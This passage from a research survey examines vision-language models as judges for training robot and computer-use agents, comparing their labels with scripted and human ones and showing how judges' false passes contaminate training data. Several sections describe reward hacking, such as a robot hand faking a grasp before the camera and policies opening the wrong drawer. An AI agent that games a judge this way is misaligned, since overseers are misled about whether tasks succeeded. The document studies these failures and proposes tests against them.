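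A correct description doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, so a written explanation that mentions the right facts is weak evidence that the label is right. Guan and colleagues asked several VLMs whether the gripper was still holding the cube and whether the attempt had succeeded. A held cube always means failure in these tasks. On the stacking task, the verdicts of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 had almost no statistical link to whether the same model had reported a grasp. The link was clear for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

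### How training finds the errors

A judge's mistakes on a fixed set of recorded videos stay as common as they were in the recordings. During training, however, the agent shifts toward whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, so overrated behaviour becomes more common even if it was rare at first. A web agent whose judge accepts failed runs would likewise produce more of those failures.

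Agents can exploit human judges too, at least when the judges see the robot through only one camera. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the experiments by Christiano and his co-authors. A robot that was meant to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The human evaluators preferred these clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

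A 2025 student project at Stanford University found much the same problem with a VLM. In a task called FetchReach, the students trained a simulated arm to move its gripper to a red target. Gemma-3 provided the rewards by scoring images of the scene. Its scores correlated fairly well (0.6) with the gripper's true distance from the target when the gripper moved parallel to the image, but not when it moved towards or away from the camera. In over 80% of 100 tests, the trained arm stopped in front of or behind the target, along the camera's line of sight. The report gives the arm's success rate as 7% in one place and 0% in another.

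The students then trained a new policy with a front view in half of the simulations and a side view in the other half. The success rate rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended fairly close to the target. This was one task with few training runs, and the VLM gave scores, not preferences. But a judge that compares two images from the same camera would have the same difficulty with depth.

Fresh labels can prevent some exploitation. A reward model may overrate a behaviour because no label has covered it. In PEBBLE and RL-VLM-F, the agent soon produces that behaviour, the judge compares it with something better, and the new label corrects the reward model, which then rescores all stored experience. This works only if the judge can see what is wrong. A person who mistakenly thinks the hand is holding the object will make the same mistake in the next round, and the new labels will reinforce it.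 The white lines and the second camera worked because they gave the judge information it had lacked.

### When success and exploitation rise together

Exploitation can be less obvious than an arm that never reaches its target. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer, without completing the task, in 14.1%. They continued its training with different rewards, including two ready-made models that score videos of robots, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, both kept fixed during training. The table shows the change in each outcome in percentage points.

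| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with unnamed objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The success rate rose with either reward model, so training appeared to be working. But Robometer could barely tell one drawer from another, scoring a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. It had looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and Robometer's high accuracy on these hid its weakness.

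Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make that failure more common. The algorithm maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. For this kind of training, the ideal result has a simple form. If the initial policy produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$ and the trajectory earns reward $r(\tau)$, the new probability is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

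where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, the formula would multiply successes by 3.6, wrong-drawer failures by 3.4 and other failures by 1.4. After rescaling so that the total is 100%, successes would make up 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures 23%. This is only a rough calculation with a convenient value of $\beta$, but the trained policies came close to it, with 27% and 25%.

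When the penalty is weak enough, only the very highest scores matter. In two runs of a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could choose only among 24 fixed sources of randomness for the policy, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell. The usual warning sign of reward hacking is a falling success rate, which would never have appeared in the main experiment.

The effect carried over to a real robot. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on task completion.

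### Testing a reward before training

The formula also predicts which failures will become more common, using only attempts by the initial policy. Luo and colleagues ran that policy once, sorted the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scored them all with the reward model. On the drawer task, they expected wrong-drawer failures to become more common if those failures scored higher than the average attempt.

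Which scores to compare depends on what else the agent can do. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube while a similar cube was nearby, and it chose between them mainly by position. When it stacked the wrong cube, it did so instead of stacking the right one, so Luo and colleagues compared the scores of those two outcomes. They predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement the rate rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero. The test was correct in all nine of their main experiments, and they had made seven of the predictions before training.

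The test needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In simulation, a program can label the attempts. On a real robot, a person could watch the videos, which is much less work than labelling every attempt during training. But the person has to know which failures to look for, because a test that only sorted attempts into successes and failures would have missed the wrong-drawer problem.

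Training more gently doesn't fix a reward that fails the test, because wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, their program put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started and rendered the images again for scoring, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. As the last row of the table shows, this worked about as well as rewarding true task completion. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. A simpler method, setting the reward to zero whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

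This repair needs a simulator during training, since nobody can put a real drawer back and film the same attempt again. It also deals only with mistakes about which object the robot moved, so it would not have helped with the cube below the rim of the tray, where the robot was holding the right object.

The experiment may overstate the danger for methods such as RL-VLM-F, which collect new comparisons during training. If the VLM can tell the drawers apart when shown them side by side, its new labels could correct the reward once the agent starts opening the wrong one. Otherwise, the new labels will repeat the mistake.

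## How do agents trained on VLM labels compare with agents trained on human labels?

Label accuracy only partly predicts how an agent will behave, so the best test of a labeller is to train agents on its labels and observe them. Researchers have often compared VLM labels with a scripted teacher's labels in this way, and a few have compared scripted labels with human ones. Together, these results don't show that a VLM that matches a scripted teacher would also match people, and very little evidence compares VLM labels with human labels directly.

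### VLM labels against scripted labels

In the SPEAR experiment, Wu and colleagues ran two baselines that differ mainly in the source of their labels. PEBBLE got its labels from a scripted teacher, and RL-VLM-F got them from the open model InternVL3-78B. The table shows success rates in percent over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Scripted teacher (PEBBLE) | VLM judge (RL-VLM-F) |
|---|---|---|
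| Open drawer | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Close drawer | 88.1 | 98.8 |
| Press button | 41.2 | 17.9 |
| Soccer | 91.0 | 75.4 |
| Close door | 73.0 | 95.7 |
| Open window | 5.3 | 69.2 |
| Average | 51.4 | 65.1 |

Agents trained on VLM labels seem to have done better on average than agents trained on a scripted teacher's labels, even though the VLM abstains and makes mistakes while the teacher's labels are correct by definition. Most of this lead comes from the window task. Without that task, the VLM-labelled agents average 64.3% and the teacher-labelled agents 60.7%, and the teacher-labelled agents are ahead on two of the other five tasks. On soccer, the VLM-labelled agents led by 88.2% to 70.5% halfway through training but trailed by the end.

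The number of labels can't explain the VLM's lead. Both methods used 40 comparisons after every 10,000 steps, and Wu and colleagues did not replace the pairs on which the VLM abstained. When they counted abstentions on the drawer task, the VLM had abstained on more than half of RL-VLM-F's queries. The scripted teacher therefore probably supplied about twice as many usable labels on that task, but the agents trained on its labels still did worse.

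The two baselines also differed in how they chose pairs, with PEBBLE picking those on which its reward model was uncertain and RL-VLM-F picking at random. Christiano and colleagues found that a rule similar to PEBBLE's, though meant to help, made results worse on some tasks. The SPEAR paper also specifies single-image segments only for the two VLM methods. If PEBBLE's scripted teacher compared longer segments, its reward model had to assign credit among the steps in each segment, which RL-VLM-F's did not. The 13.7-point gap is therefore a difference between two complete methods, and the labels may account for only part of it.

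The PRIMT experiments come closer to a controlled test. Wang and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and the same rule for choosing pairs in all their methods, and included a scripted-teacher baseline called PrefGT. PRIMT was competitive with PrefGT across eight tasks and generally learned faster at first. It finished ahead on two, sweeping a cube into a hole and inserting a peg from the side.

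But PRIMT also used trajectories that a language model wrote or edited, and PrefGT did not. RL-VLM-F is a fairer comparison for PrefGT because it had no extra trajectories either, and it performed worse than PrefGT. The paper has no baseline that combines a scripted teacher with PRIMT's extra trajectories, which would have shown how much of PRIMT's success came from its labels.

### Why a scripted teacher is not an upper bound

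Wang and colleagues describe PrefGT as an upper bound in theory. A scripted teacher's labels always match its reward, but benchmark designers write that reward to help an agent learn, so it usually rewards more than success. Suppose a drawer task gives up to 4 points for a firm grip on the handle and up to 6 for how far the drawer is open. One attempt grips the handle perfectly without moving the drawer and scores 4. Another hooks the drawer with a fingertip, pulls it halfway open and scores 3. The scripted teacher prefers the first attempt, while a person or a VLM given the instruction "open the drawer" would prefer the second.

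Something like this probably happened with Sweep Into, the only task on which VLM methods beat scripted labels in both the PRIMT and RL-VLM-F experiments. The likely cause is the grasping bonus that Wang and colleagues pointed to.

PRIMT, like most papers in this literature, measures label accuracy by counting every disagreement with the scripted teacher as the judge's mistake. On a task with a poor reward, a better judge could therefore get a lower score.

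Some further evidence suggests that disagreeing with the scripted teacher can help. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a labeller on videos of Meta-World attempts. The labeller is a CLIP-based network that scores a video against an instruction, and it is smaller than the VLMs used as judges. Its training videos came in three grades: expert attempts, attempts that stopped after half the stages of the task, and random movement. It therefore learned to rank attempts by how much of the task they completed, rather than by the benchmark's reward.

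On the button task, this network agreed with the scripted teacher on 93% of pairs. Agents trained on its labels succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for agents trained on scripted labels. With two other training algorithms, agents trained on the network's labels led by 5 and 9 points. On closing a drawer, where the labels agreed 96% of the time, the network's labels were better by 16 and 12 points with two algorithms and worse by 1 with the third. It is surprising that so few differing labels should matter so much. With five runs per condition, some of the smaller gaps may be chance, but the 17.5-point gap on the button task is nearly five times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

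Agents trained on preference labels can outperform agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. In simulated robotics, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than agents trained on the reward used to generate those labels. They suggest that a learned reward is also high for behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful guidance sooner.

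### Scripted labels against human labels

Christiano and colleagues also compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on scripted labels. People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Most of these people were contractors, but one of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks because time was short. In robotics, human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted labels to equally useful, depending on the task. In most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer scripted labels.

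There were exceptions in both directions. On Ant, a four-legged robot, agents trained on human labels did significantly better than those trained on the scripted teacher's labels. The human labelers had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which proved good guidance for learning to walk. The benchmark's reward contained a similar bonus, but it helped less. The human advantage was therefore partly due to the instructions, and a VLM given the same sentence in its prompt might have done just as well.

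In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so scripted labels based on the score gave it little to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels beat even one trained directly on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. But in Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds from that game are confusing to watch.

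Each human result in these experiments comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average three or five, so a modest difference on any one task could be luck. Some of the human disadvantage may also have come from the contractors' uneven pace rather than their judgement. Their labels could bunch up on whatever the agent was doing at the time, a problem that a program or a VLM would not have.

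Metcalf and colleagues provide much firmer evidence. They did ten runs per condition and had 50 people judge every pair, but they tested only three tasks with one simulated walker. The scores are again fractions of what an agent achieves on the benchmark's reward, averaged over each period.

| Task | Up to the last labels: human | Up to the last labels: scripted | After the last labels: human | After the last labels: scripted |
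|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labels were still arriving, agents trained on human labels performed almost the same as agents trained on scripted labels. A gap opened during the next 310,000 steps, when the agents trained on a fixed reward model, so a shorter experiment would have made the two kinds of label look equivalent. Metcalf and colleagues think the gap arose because the reward models that learned from people generalised less well to behaviour close to the target.

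Agreement between the labels didn't predict these results. After the first round, for which everyone had labelled the same clips, people agreed with the scripted teacher on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and only 58% for running. Yet the two groups of agents differed least on running at that point. People often called a pair equal, which the scripted teacher never did. Metcalf and colleagues suspect that those ties helped early in training, which makes sense because a tie trains the reward model to give two equally clumsy clips similar rewards.

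Agreement among people was no better a guide. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people agreed most just before their labels fell behind the scripted teacher's. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the walking agent scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on are mostly obvious ones that teach the reward model little. The same might be true of the pairs a VLM labels most confidently.

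Combining fifty votes reduces the effect of individual mistakes but not of a standard that the voters share. If most people think a brisk gait looks like better walking, they will agree strongly and the agent may start to run, as the "walk" agent did. The deliberately flawed scripted teachers in the B-Pref benchmark can't reproduce this effect, because they all base their labels on the benchmark's own reward. Researchers can use them to test whether an algorithm copes with careless answers, but not what happens when people want something slightly different from what the benchmark measures.

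### Ten labels copied to thousands of pairs

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a more recent comparison in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VOTP, starts with only ten labelled pairs of clips and copies the preferences to pairs that look similar. A network trained on videos of human activities turns each clip into a vector. The algorithm then matches the labelled clips with the unlabelled ones so that the vectors of matched clips are as close together as possible overall.

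Suppose a labeller preferred clip A to clip B, and we want a label for clips C and D. A and B each have a weight of 0.5 to divide between C and D. If 0.4 of A's weight goes to C and 0.1 to D, and B's weight is split the other way, the score for C over D is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The highest possible score is 0.25, so this is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With many labelled pairs, VOTP adds up their contributions. It keeps only scores far enough from zero (more than about 0.4 away in the Meta-World tasks).

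Luu and colleagues mostly used a scripted teacher for the ten labels, but also ran the method with human labels. Four people with no background in robotics labelled the Meta-World pairs, and the locomotion labels came from an earlier study. All agents learned from fixed recordings. The last column below shows agents trained by the same algorithm with every reward set to zero, so they could do little more than imitate the recordings. A locomotion score of 100 roughly matches an expert, and the four Meta-World scores are success rates.

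| Recordings | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, practice data | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

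The average score is 3.1 points lower with human labels than with scripted ones, and the two walker datasets account for the whole drop. On the other five, human labels did as well as scripted ones overall. On the walker's half-expert recordings, human labels apparently made the agents worse, since agents trained with no reward scored about 10 points higher. Luu and colleagues don't explain the drop. A single odd answer may have caused it, since with only ten labels each is a tenth of the evidence, and VOTP may copy it to thousands of other pairs.

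The zero-reward column also shows that labels can make little difference in some of these tests. On Drawer Open, the gap between imitating the recordings and using scripted labels is only about 10 points, so two labellers could differ quite a lot in quality and still produce similar agents.

Luu and colleagues report that scripted labels for one dataset, the hopper's practice recordings, were ineffective with every baseline, even in large quantities. They used human labels for that dataset in their main results, where VOTP scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 from training on the benchmark's reward. This is the clearest case in their experiments of human labels working where scripted labels did not, although it appears only in a footnote.

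Scripted labels are a fair guide to human labels on simple manipulation tasks, but they are less reliable when it matters how the agent moves. Most robotics papers use scripted teachers to compare training methods, but none of the three studies shows whether these teachers rank the methods in the same order as people would.

### VLM labels against human labels

RL-VLM-F, VARP, PRIMT, ERL-VLM, PLARE and SPEAR compare their results with those from scripted labels, other automatic methods, or both. None of them reports training one group of agents on a VLM's labels and another on human labels for the same pairs. Such a study may exist in driving, navigation or video games, but the robotics literature on VLM judges isn't based on one.

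The studies that had people and VLMs label the same pairs of robot videos, such as R2S-Eval, compared only the labels. Their agreement rates can't substitute for a comparison of agents, because running had the lowest label agreement in Metcalf's first round but the smallest gap between agents trained on the two kinds of labels.

We also can't work out how often a VLM agrees with people from how often each agrees with a scripted teacher. Suppose the VLM agrees with the teacher on 80% of pairs, and people agree with the same teacher on 75%. If the VLM and the people disagree with the teacher on entirely different pairs, they disagree with each other on 45% of pairs and agree on only 55%. If the VLM's 20% all fall within the people's 25%, perhaps because the teacher rewards grasping and neither set of labels reflects that bonus, they agree on 95%. The same two accuracy figures therefore fit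 both a VLM that could plausibly replace people and one that could not.

The closest thing to a direct comparison combines results from two studies, PLARE and VOTP. Both used fixed recordings of the same four Meta-World tasks. The recordings were almost certainly the same, because both papers report identical success rates for imitation on every task. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Imitation | RL-VLM-F, 10,000 VLM comparisons | PLARE, 10,000 VLM comparisons | VOTP, 10 human comparisons |
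|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| Average | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

On average, the agents trained on human labels performed between the two groups trained on VLM labels. The order varied by task. Agents trained on human labels were well ahead on the door task, and those trained with PLARE were well ahead on the drawer task.

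VOTP did as well with ten scripted labels as with human labels, so its success is mostly due to the copying. Without the copying, agents trained on ten scripted labels succeeded only 31% of the time, which was worse than imitation. Neither study applied VOTP's copying to a VLM's labels, and their training algorithms also differed, so the results don't show that one human label is worth a thousand from a VLM. The table does suggest that either source can be of some use on these tasks, and that the choice of training method can matter as much as the choice of labeller.

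*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reported a more direct test with language models years ago, in which summarising systems trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. This is a good reason to expect AI labels to work in general, but it is little evidence about whether a VLM can judge movement, depth or force. A language model that compares two summaries reads everything the human labeller reads, whereas a VLM judging a robot may get one still image of an event that a person would watch as a video.

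### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would train separate agents on labels from a VLM, from people and, where the benchmark has a reward, from a scripted teacher. Including the scripted teacher would allow comparison with earlier papers. The test should include some tasks where the labels are likely to differ between sources, such as sweeping a cube or walking with a natural gait, because easy drawer tasks would probably show little difference between the agents.

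It is hard to give every labeller the same pairs, because agents that learn from different labels behave differently and produce different clips. In Metcalf's study, only the first round used identical pairs for both sources. The experiment therefore needs two parts. In the first, every labeller would judge the same pairs from fixed recordings, which isolates the quality of the labels. In the second, the agents would keep learning, and each source would label the same number of pairs from its own agents, which tests whether its labels can correct new mistakes as they appear.

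The labellers should also see the same clips, read the same instructions and have the same options, including any option to abstain or call a tie. Christiano and colleagues found that getting the same results would take significantly more comparisons of single frames than of clips, so a study that showed videos to people and still images to the VLM would partly measure the effect of the format. Differences in instructions could also affect the comparison, as in Ant, where one phrase may have decided which labels produced the better agent.

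An equal budget could mean an equal number of labels or an equal amount of money. It would be worth reporting both, since comparing equal numbers of labels shows whose are better and comparing equal spending shows which to buy. Human labels for such a study need not cost much. If five people each judged 2,000 pairs at 5 seconds a pair, the work would take about 14 hours. Christiano and colleagues priced five hours of labelling at about $36, based on the US minimum wage. At that rate, the labels would cost about $100 per task. Longer clips and fairer pay might multiply that several times, but a robotics laboratory could still afford it.

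Having several people judge each pair provides a majority label and also shows how often one person disagrees with the others. Without that disagreement rate, we can't tell whether 85% agreement between a VLM and people is poor or close to the best possible. The researchers could also train two groups of agents, each on labels from a separate crowd. If agents trained on VLM labels differ from these agents by no more than the two groups differ from each other, the VLM is a good enough substitute for people on that task.

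People who gave no labels should then judge the finished agents by watching videos from two groups side by side, in random order, without knowing which group is which. The benchmark's reward is a poor measure because it is biased towards the scripted teacher, and the original labellers might prefer the habits they taught. The new judges also need a camera angle that no labeller had, or a gripper that only appears to hold an object could fool them too. They should be free to report anything that looks wrong, even if the instructions didn't mention it, such as a walker that uses only one leg.

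About 400 independent verdicts would be enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, at two standard errors. But if all 400 compared the same two agents, a preference might not be due to the labels, because agents trained on identical labels can also turn out differently. Each group needs perhaps ten training runs, each with a different sample of labels. Metcalf and colleagues did this without labelling a new set for each run, by collecting 200 pairs per round and drawing 100 of them at random, ten times. Training should also continue long after the last label, because that is when the gap in their study appeared.

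## Can VLM judges supervise web, desktop and phone agents?

Robotics research includes almost no direct comparisons between VLM labels and human ones. Research on agents that use websites, desktop programs and phone apps comes closer. Several groups have asked people to label hundreds of agent attempts, then tested VLMs against those labels. A few have also trained agents on VLM verdicts and scored those agents with checks that did not involve the VLM.

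Suppose a web agent has to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. At each step it receives a screenshot, writes some reasoning, and clicks, types or scrolls. The record of the whole attempt, called a run, takes the place of the segment in robotics. A run may have a dozen steps on a phone and a hundred on a desktop. The judge usually sees one run at a time and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent completed the task.

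Developers use the judge's verdict in three ways. They can train the agent to imitate only the runs that passed, use the verdict as a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, or pair a passed run with a failed run of the same task and train on the preference. The reward often works as a comparison too. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt is scored against the group's average, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same verdict.

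People need much longer to judge these runs than to compare two clips of a robot. Labelling 1,019 runs for *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took about 800 hours of human work, or roughly 47 minutes per run. That includes the time of three independent annotators for each run and of senior reviewers when the annotators disagreed.

The usual alternative is a checking script, a program that inspects the files, settings or web page the agent leaves behind. It plays the role of the scripted teacher in robotics, and it also makes mistakes. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 web runs and found that the benchmarks' scripts identified only 55.9% of the successful runs. One script accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that named the park. Every new task also needs its own script, which may stop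 working when the app changes.

VLM judges came into use for supervising web, desktop and phone agents in 2024. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), a device-control agent's performance in an unfamiliar setting improved by 75% after it was trained to imitate only the runs that a model approved. *DigiRL* (2024) used a VLM's judgments as the reward for a phone agent, which reached a success rate of 68.2%, compared with 17.7% for earlier agents.

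### What the judge looks at

The simplest judges receive the agent's actions and the final screenshot. This is often not enough, because the final page may not show whether the agent applied the right filter ten steps earlier. The judge from WebVoyager, a web benchmark, receives all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full action log. WebJudge, introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), lists the key points of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and reads the full action log.

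Selecting screenshots matters because irrelevant ones can worsen a judge's verdicts. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the decisive screenshot along with a growing number of others from the same run, and its verdicts got worse. Adding pure noise images that took up as much of the input had no such effect, so the problem was the competing content rather than simply the length of the input.

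The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, breaks the judgement into smaller steps:

1. From the instruction alone, a model writes a rubric of separate success criteria. When a single query both wrote and applied the rubric, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.
2. The model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and selects the most relevant few for each.
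3. It extracts the evidence from these screenshots and drops any criteria that don't apply. If the task was to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there were none, only one of the two criteria counts.
4. It scores the rubric from the action log, then again with the screenshots. Where the agent's account contradicts a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
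6. It gives a process score from 0 to 1 and a separate pass or fail for the outcome.

The process score measures how well the agent worked, while the outcome depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. In one run, an agent had to find the men's face wash that a magazine recommended and buy it on Amazon. It lost a point for noting the brand as "Caron" when the screenshot read "Cardon".

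Rosset and colleagues tested the judge's outcome verdicts on two sets of runs by the same small web agent. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and outside contractors labelled another 106. The table shows the false pass rate, which is the percentage of failed runs that the judge accepted, and the false fail rate, which is the percentage of successful runs that it rejected.

| Judge | Model | False passes, in-house set | False fails, in-house set | False passes, contractor set | False fails, contractor set |
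|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failure, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes. Giving the older judges a newer model mostly made them stricter, so they accepted fewer failures and rejected more successes. The contractors' set is the fairer test, because Rosset and colleagues used the in-house set to develop their judge. But its false-fail rates are imprecise. The accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of its 106 runs succeeded, so each successful run that a judge rejects raises the rate by about six percentage points.

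On the contractors' set, the Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as two contractors agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.58 for the judge and 0.53 to 0.57 between contractors. The contractors then read the judge's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had evidently missed a mistake that the judge had found, but others may have deferred to it, so the contractors' first verdicts are better evidence of how well the judge matches people.

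### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs in *An Illusion of Progress?*. It agreed on only 64% of runs in the contractors' set, although both tests used tasks from the same benchmark. The agents and annotators differed between the tests, and the standard for success probably did too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had called successful and considered eight to be failures.

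Changing the prompt can also make a VLM judge accept fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has human labels for 272 desktop runs, about half of them successful. One VLM, GLM-4.5V, passed 29% of the failures and rejected 7% of the successes when its prompt only asked whether the agent had completed the task. With a more demanding prompt that also asked for the first error and any redundant steps, it passed 17% of the failures and rejected 23% of the successes.

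Combining judges can reduce both kinds of error if they can abstain when they disagree. In the same test, a group of three judges gave a verdict only when they were unanimous. They passed about 7% of the failures, rejected about 4% of the successes and gave no verdict on about 35% of the runs (calculated from the published rates). Discarding the runs without a verdict is practical when an agent can easily produce more. But the judges probably disagree most on difficult tasks, so the remaining data would contain fewer of them.

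Some papers report false positives as a share of all runs instead of failed runs, which makes the rate look lower. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 4.7% for a judge that wrongly passed seven of 150 human-labelled runs. If 70 of the 150 runs had failed, the judge's false-pass rate as a share of failed runs would be 10%.

A judge that relies on screenshots can't check what they don't show. For example, an agent may have to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot shows the file size. Judges can do better with additional data. In *WebRetriever* (2026), a judge that also read the requests a web page sent to its server agreed with people on 97% of runs, compared with 87% for WebJudge. The two judges used different models, though, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that inspects the application itself before giving a verdict. On AndroidWorld,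 a set of phone tasks, this judge abstained on 18% of the runs and had a false-pass rate of 7.7%, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary VLM judge.

### How false passes contaminate the training data

If a judge wrongly fails a good run, that run is discarded but the agent can usually produce another, whereas wrongly passing a bad run puts a failure into the training data. When most runs fail, even a low false-pass rate lets in many failures.

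Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 20 succeed. The judge passes 90% of the successes and 15% of the failures:

- 20 successes × 0.90 = 18 accepted successes
- 80 failures × 0.15 = 12 accepted failures

The judge accepts 30 runs, of which 12 (40%) are failures. Yet its verdict is correct on 86 of the 100 runs, an accuracy that would look respectable in most of the tests above.

If $s$ is the agent's success rate, $t$ the share of successes that pass and $f$ the share of failures that pass, then the share of failures in the accepted data is

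$$\frac{f(1-s)}{f(1-s) + ts}$$

With the same judge, the share of accepted runs that are failures is 14% when half of all runs succeed and 76% when only 5% do. To reduce that share to 10% when 20% of runs succeed, the judge would have to accept only 2.5% of failed runs instead of 15%. Accepting more of the successful runs would help much less. Even if the judge accepted all 20 successes in 100 runs, 12 of its 32 accepted runs would still be failures.

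The same effect appears with real runs in the contractors' set, which had about 89 failures and 17 successes. The Universal Verifier accepted only 8% of the failures, but that meant it accepted about seven failures and 12 successes, so more than a third of the runs it accepted were failures. For WebJudge with o4-mini, about 70% of the accepted runs were failures.

Training on such data can still help. In the example, filtering raises the share of successes from 20% to 60%, so an agent that copied the accepted runs perfectly would succeed three times as often. If the judge's mistakes were random, only 10% of the runs accepted in the next round would be failures. If the judge consistently missed the same kinds of failure, it would accept the copied failures again, and filtering would bring no further improvement.

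Judge errors affect preference pairs differently. If we pair a random accepted run with a random rejected run in this example, the judge reverses the true order in only about 1% of pairs. But in about 39% of pairs both runs are failures, and the agent learns to prefer the one the judge wrongly accepted.

This much contamination is avoidable in at least some settings. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators rated 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They found that 475 of the accepted runs were complete successes and the other five were partial successes, while 25 of the rejected runs were complete successes. The judge scored runs in the project's own 16 applications, so it may do less well elsewhere.

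### Agreement bias

Many VLM judges wrongly pass far more runs than they wrongly fail. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested 14 models on about 1,300 web and desktop runs and compared the models' verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' checking scripts.

Their remedy is to have the model describe success before it sees what the agent did. In the first query, the model gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes what a good run should include. For a task such as buying the cheapest phone case of a certain type, that might mean sorting by price and completing the checkout. In the second query, the model judges the run using this description. The Universal Verifier also writes its rubric before seeing the run, for much the same reason. The table shows the effect for four of the models, in percent.

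| Model | False passes, ordinary prompt | False passes, two steps | False fails, ordinary prompt | False fails, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60 | 35 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
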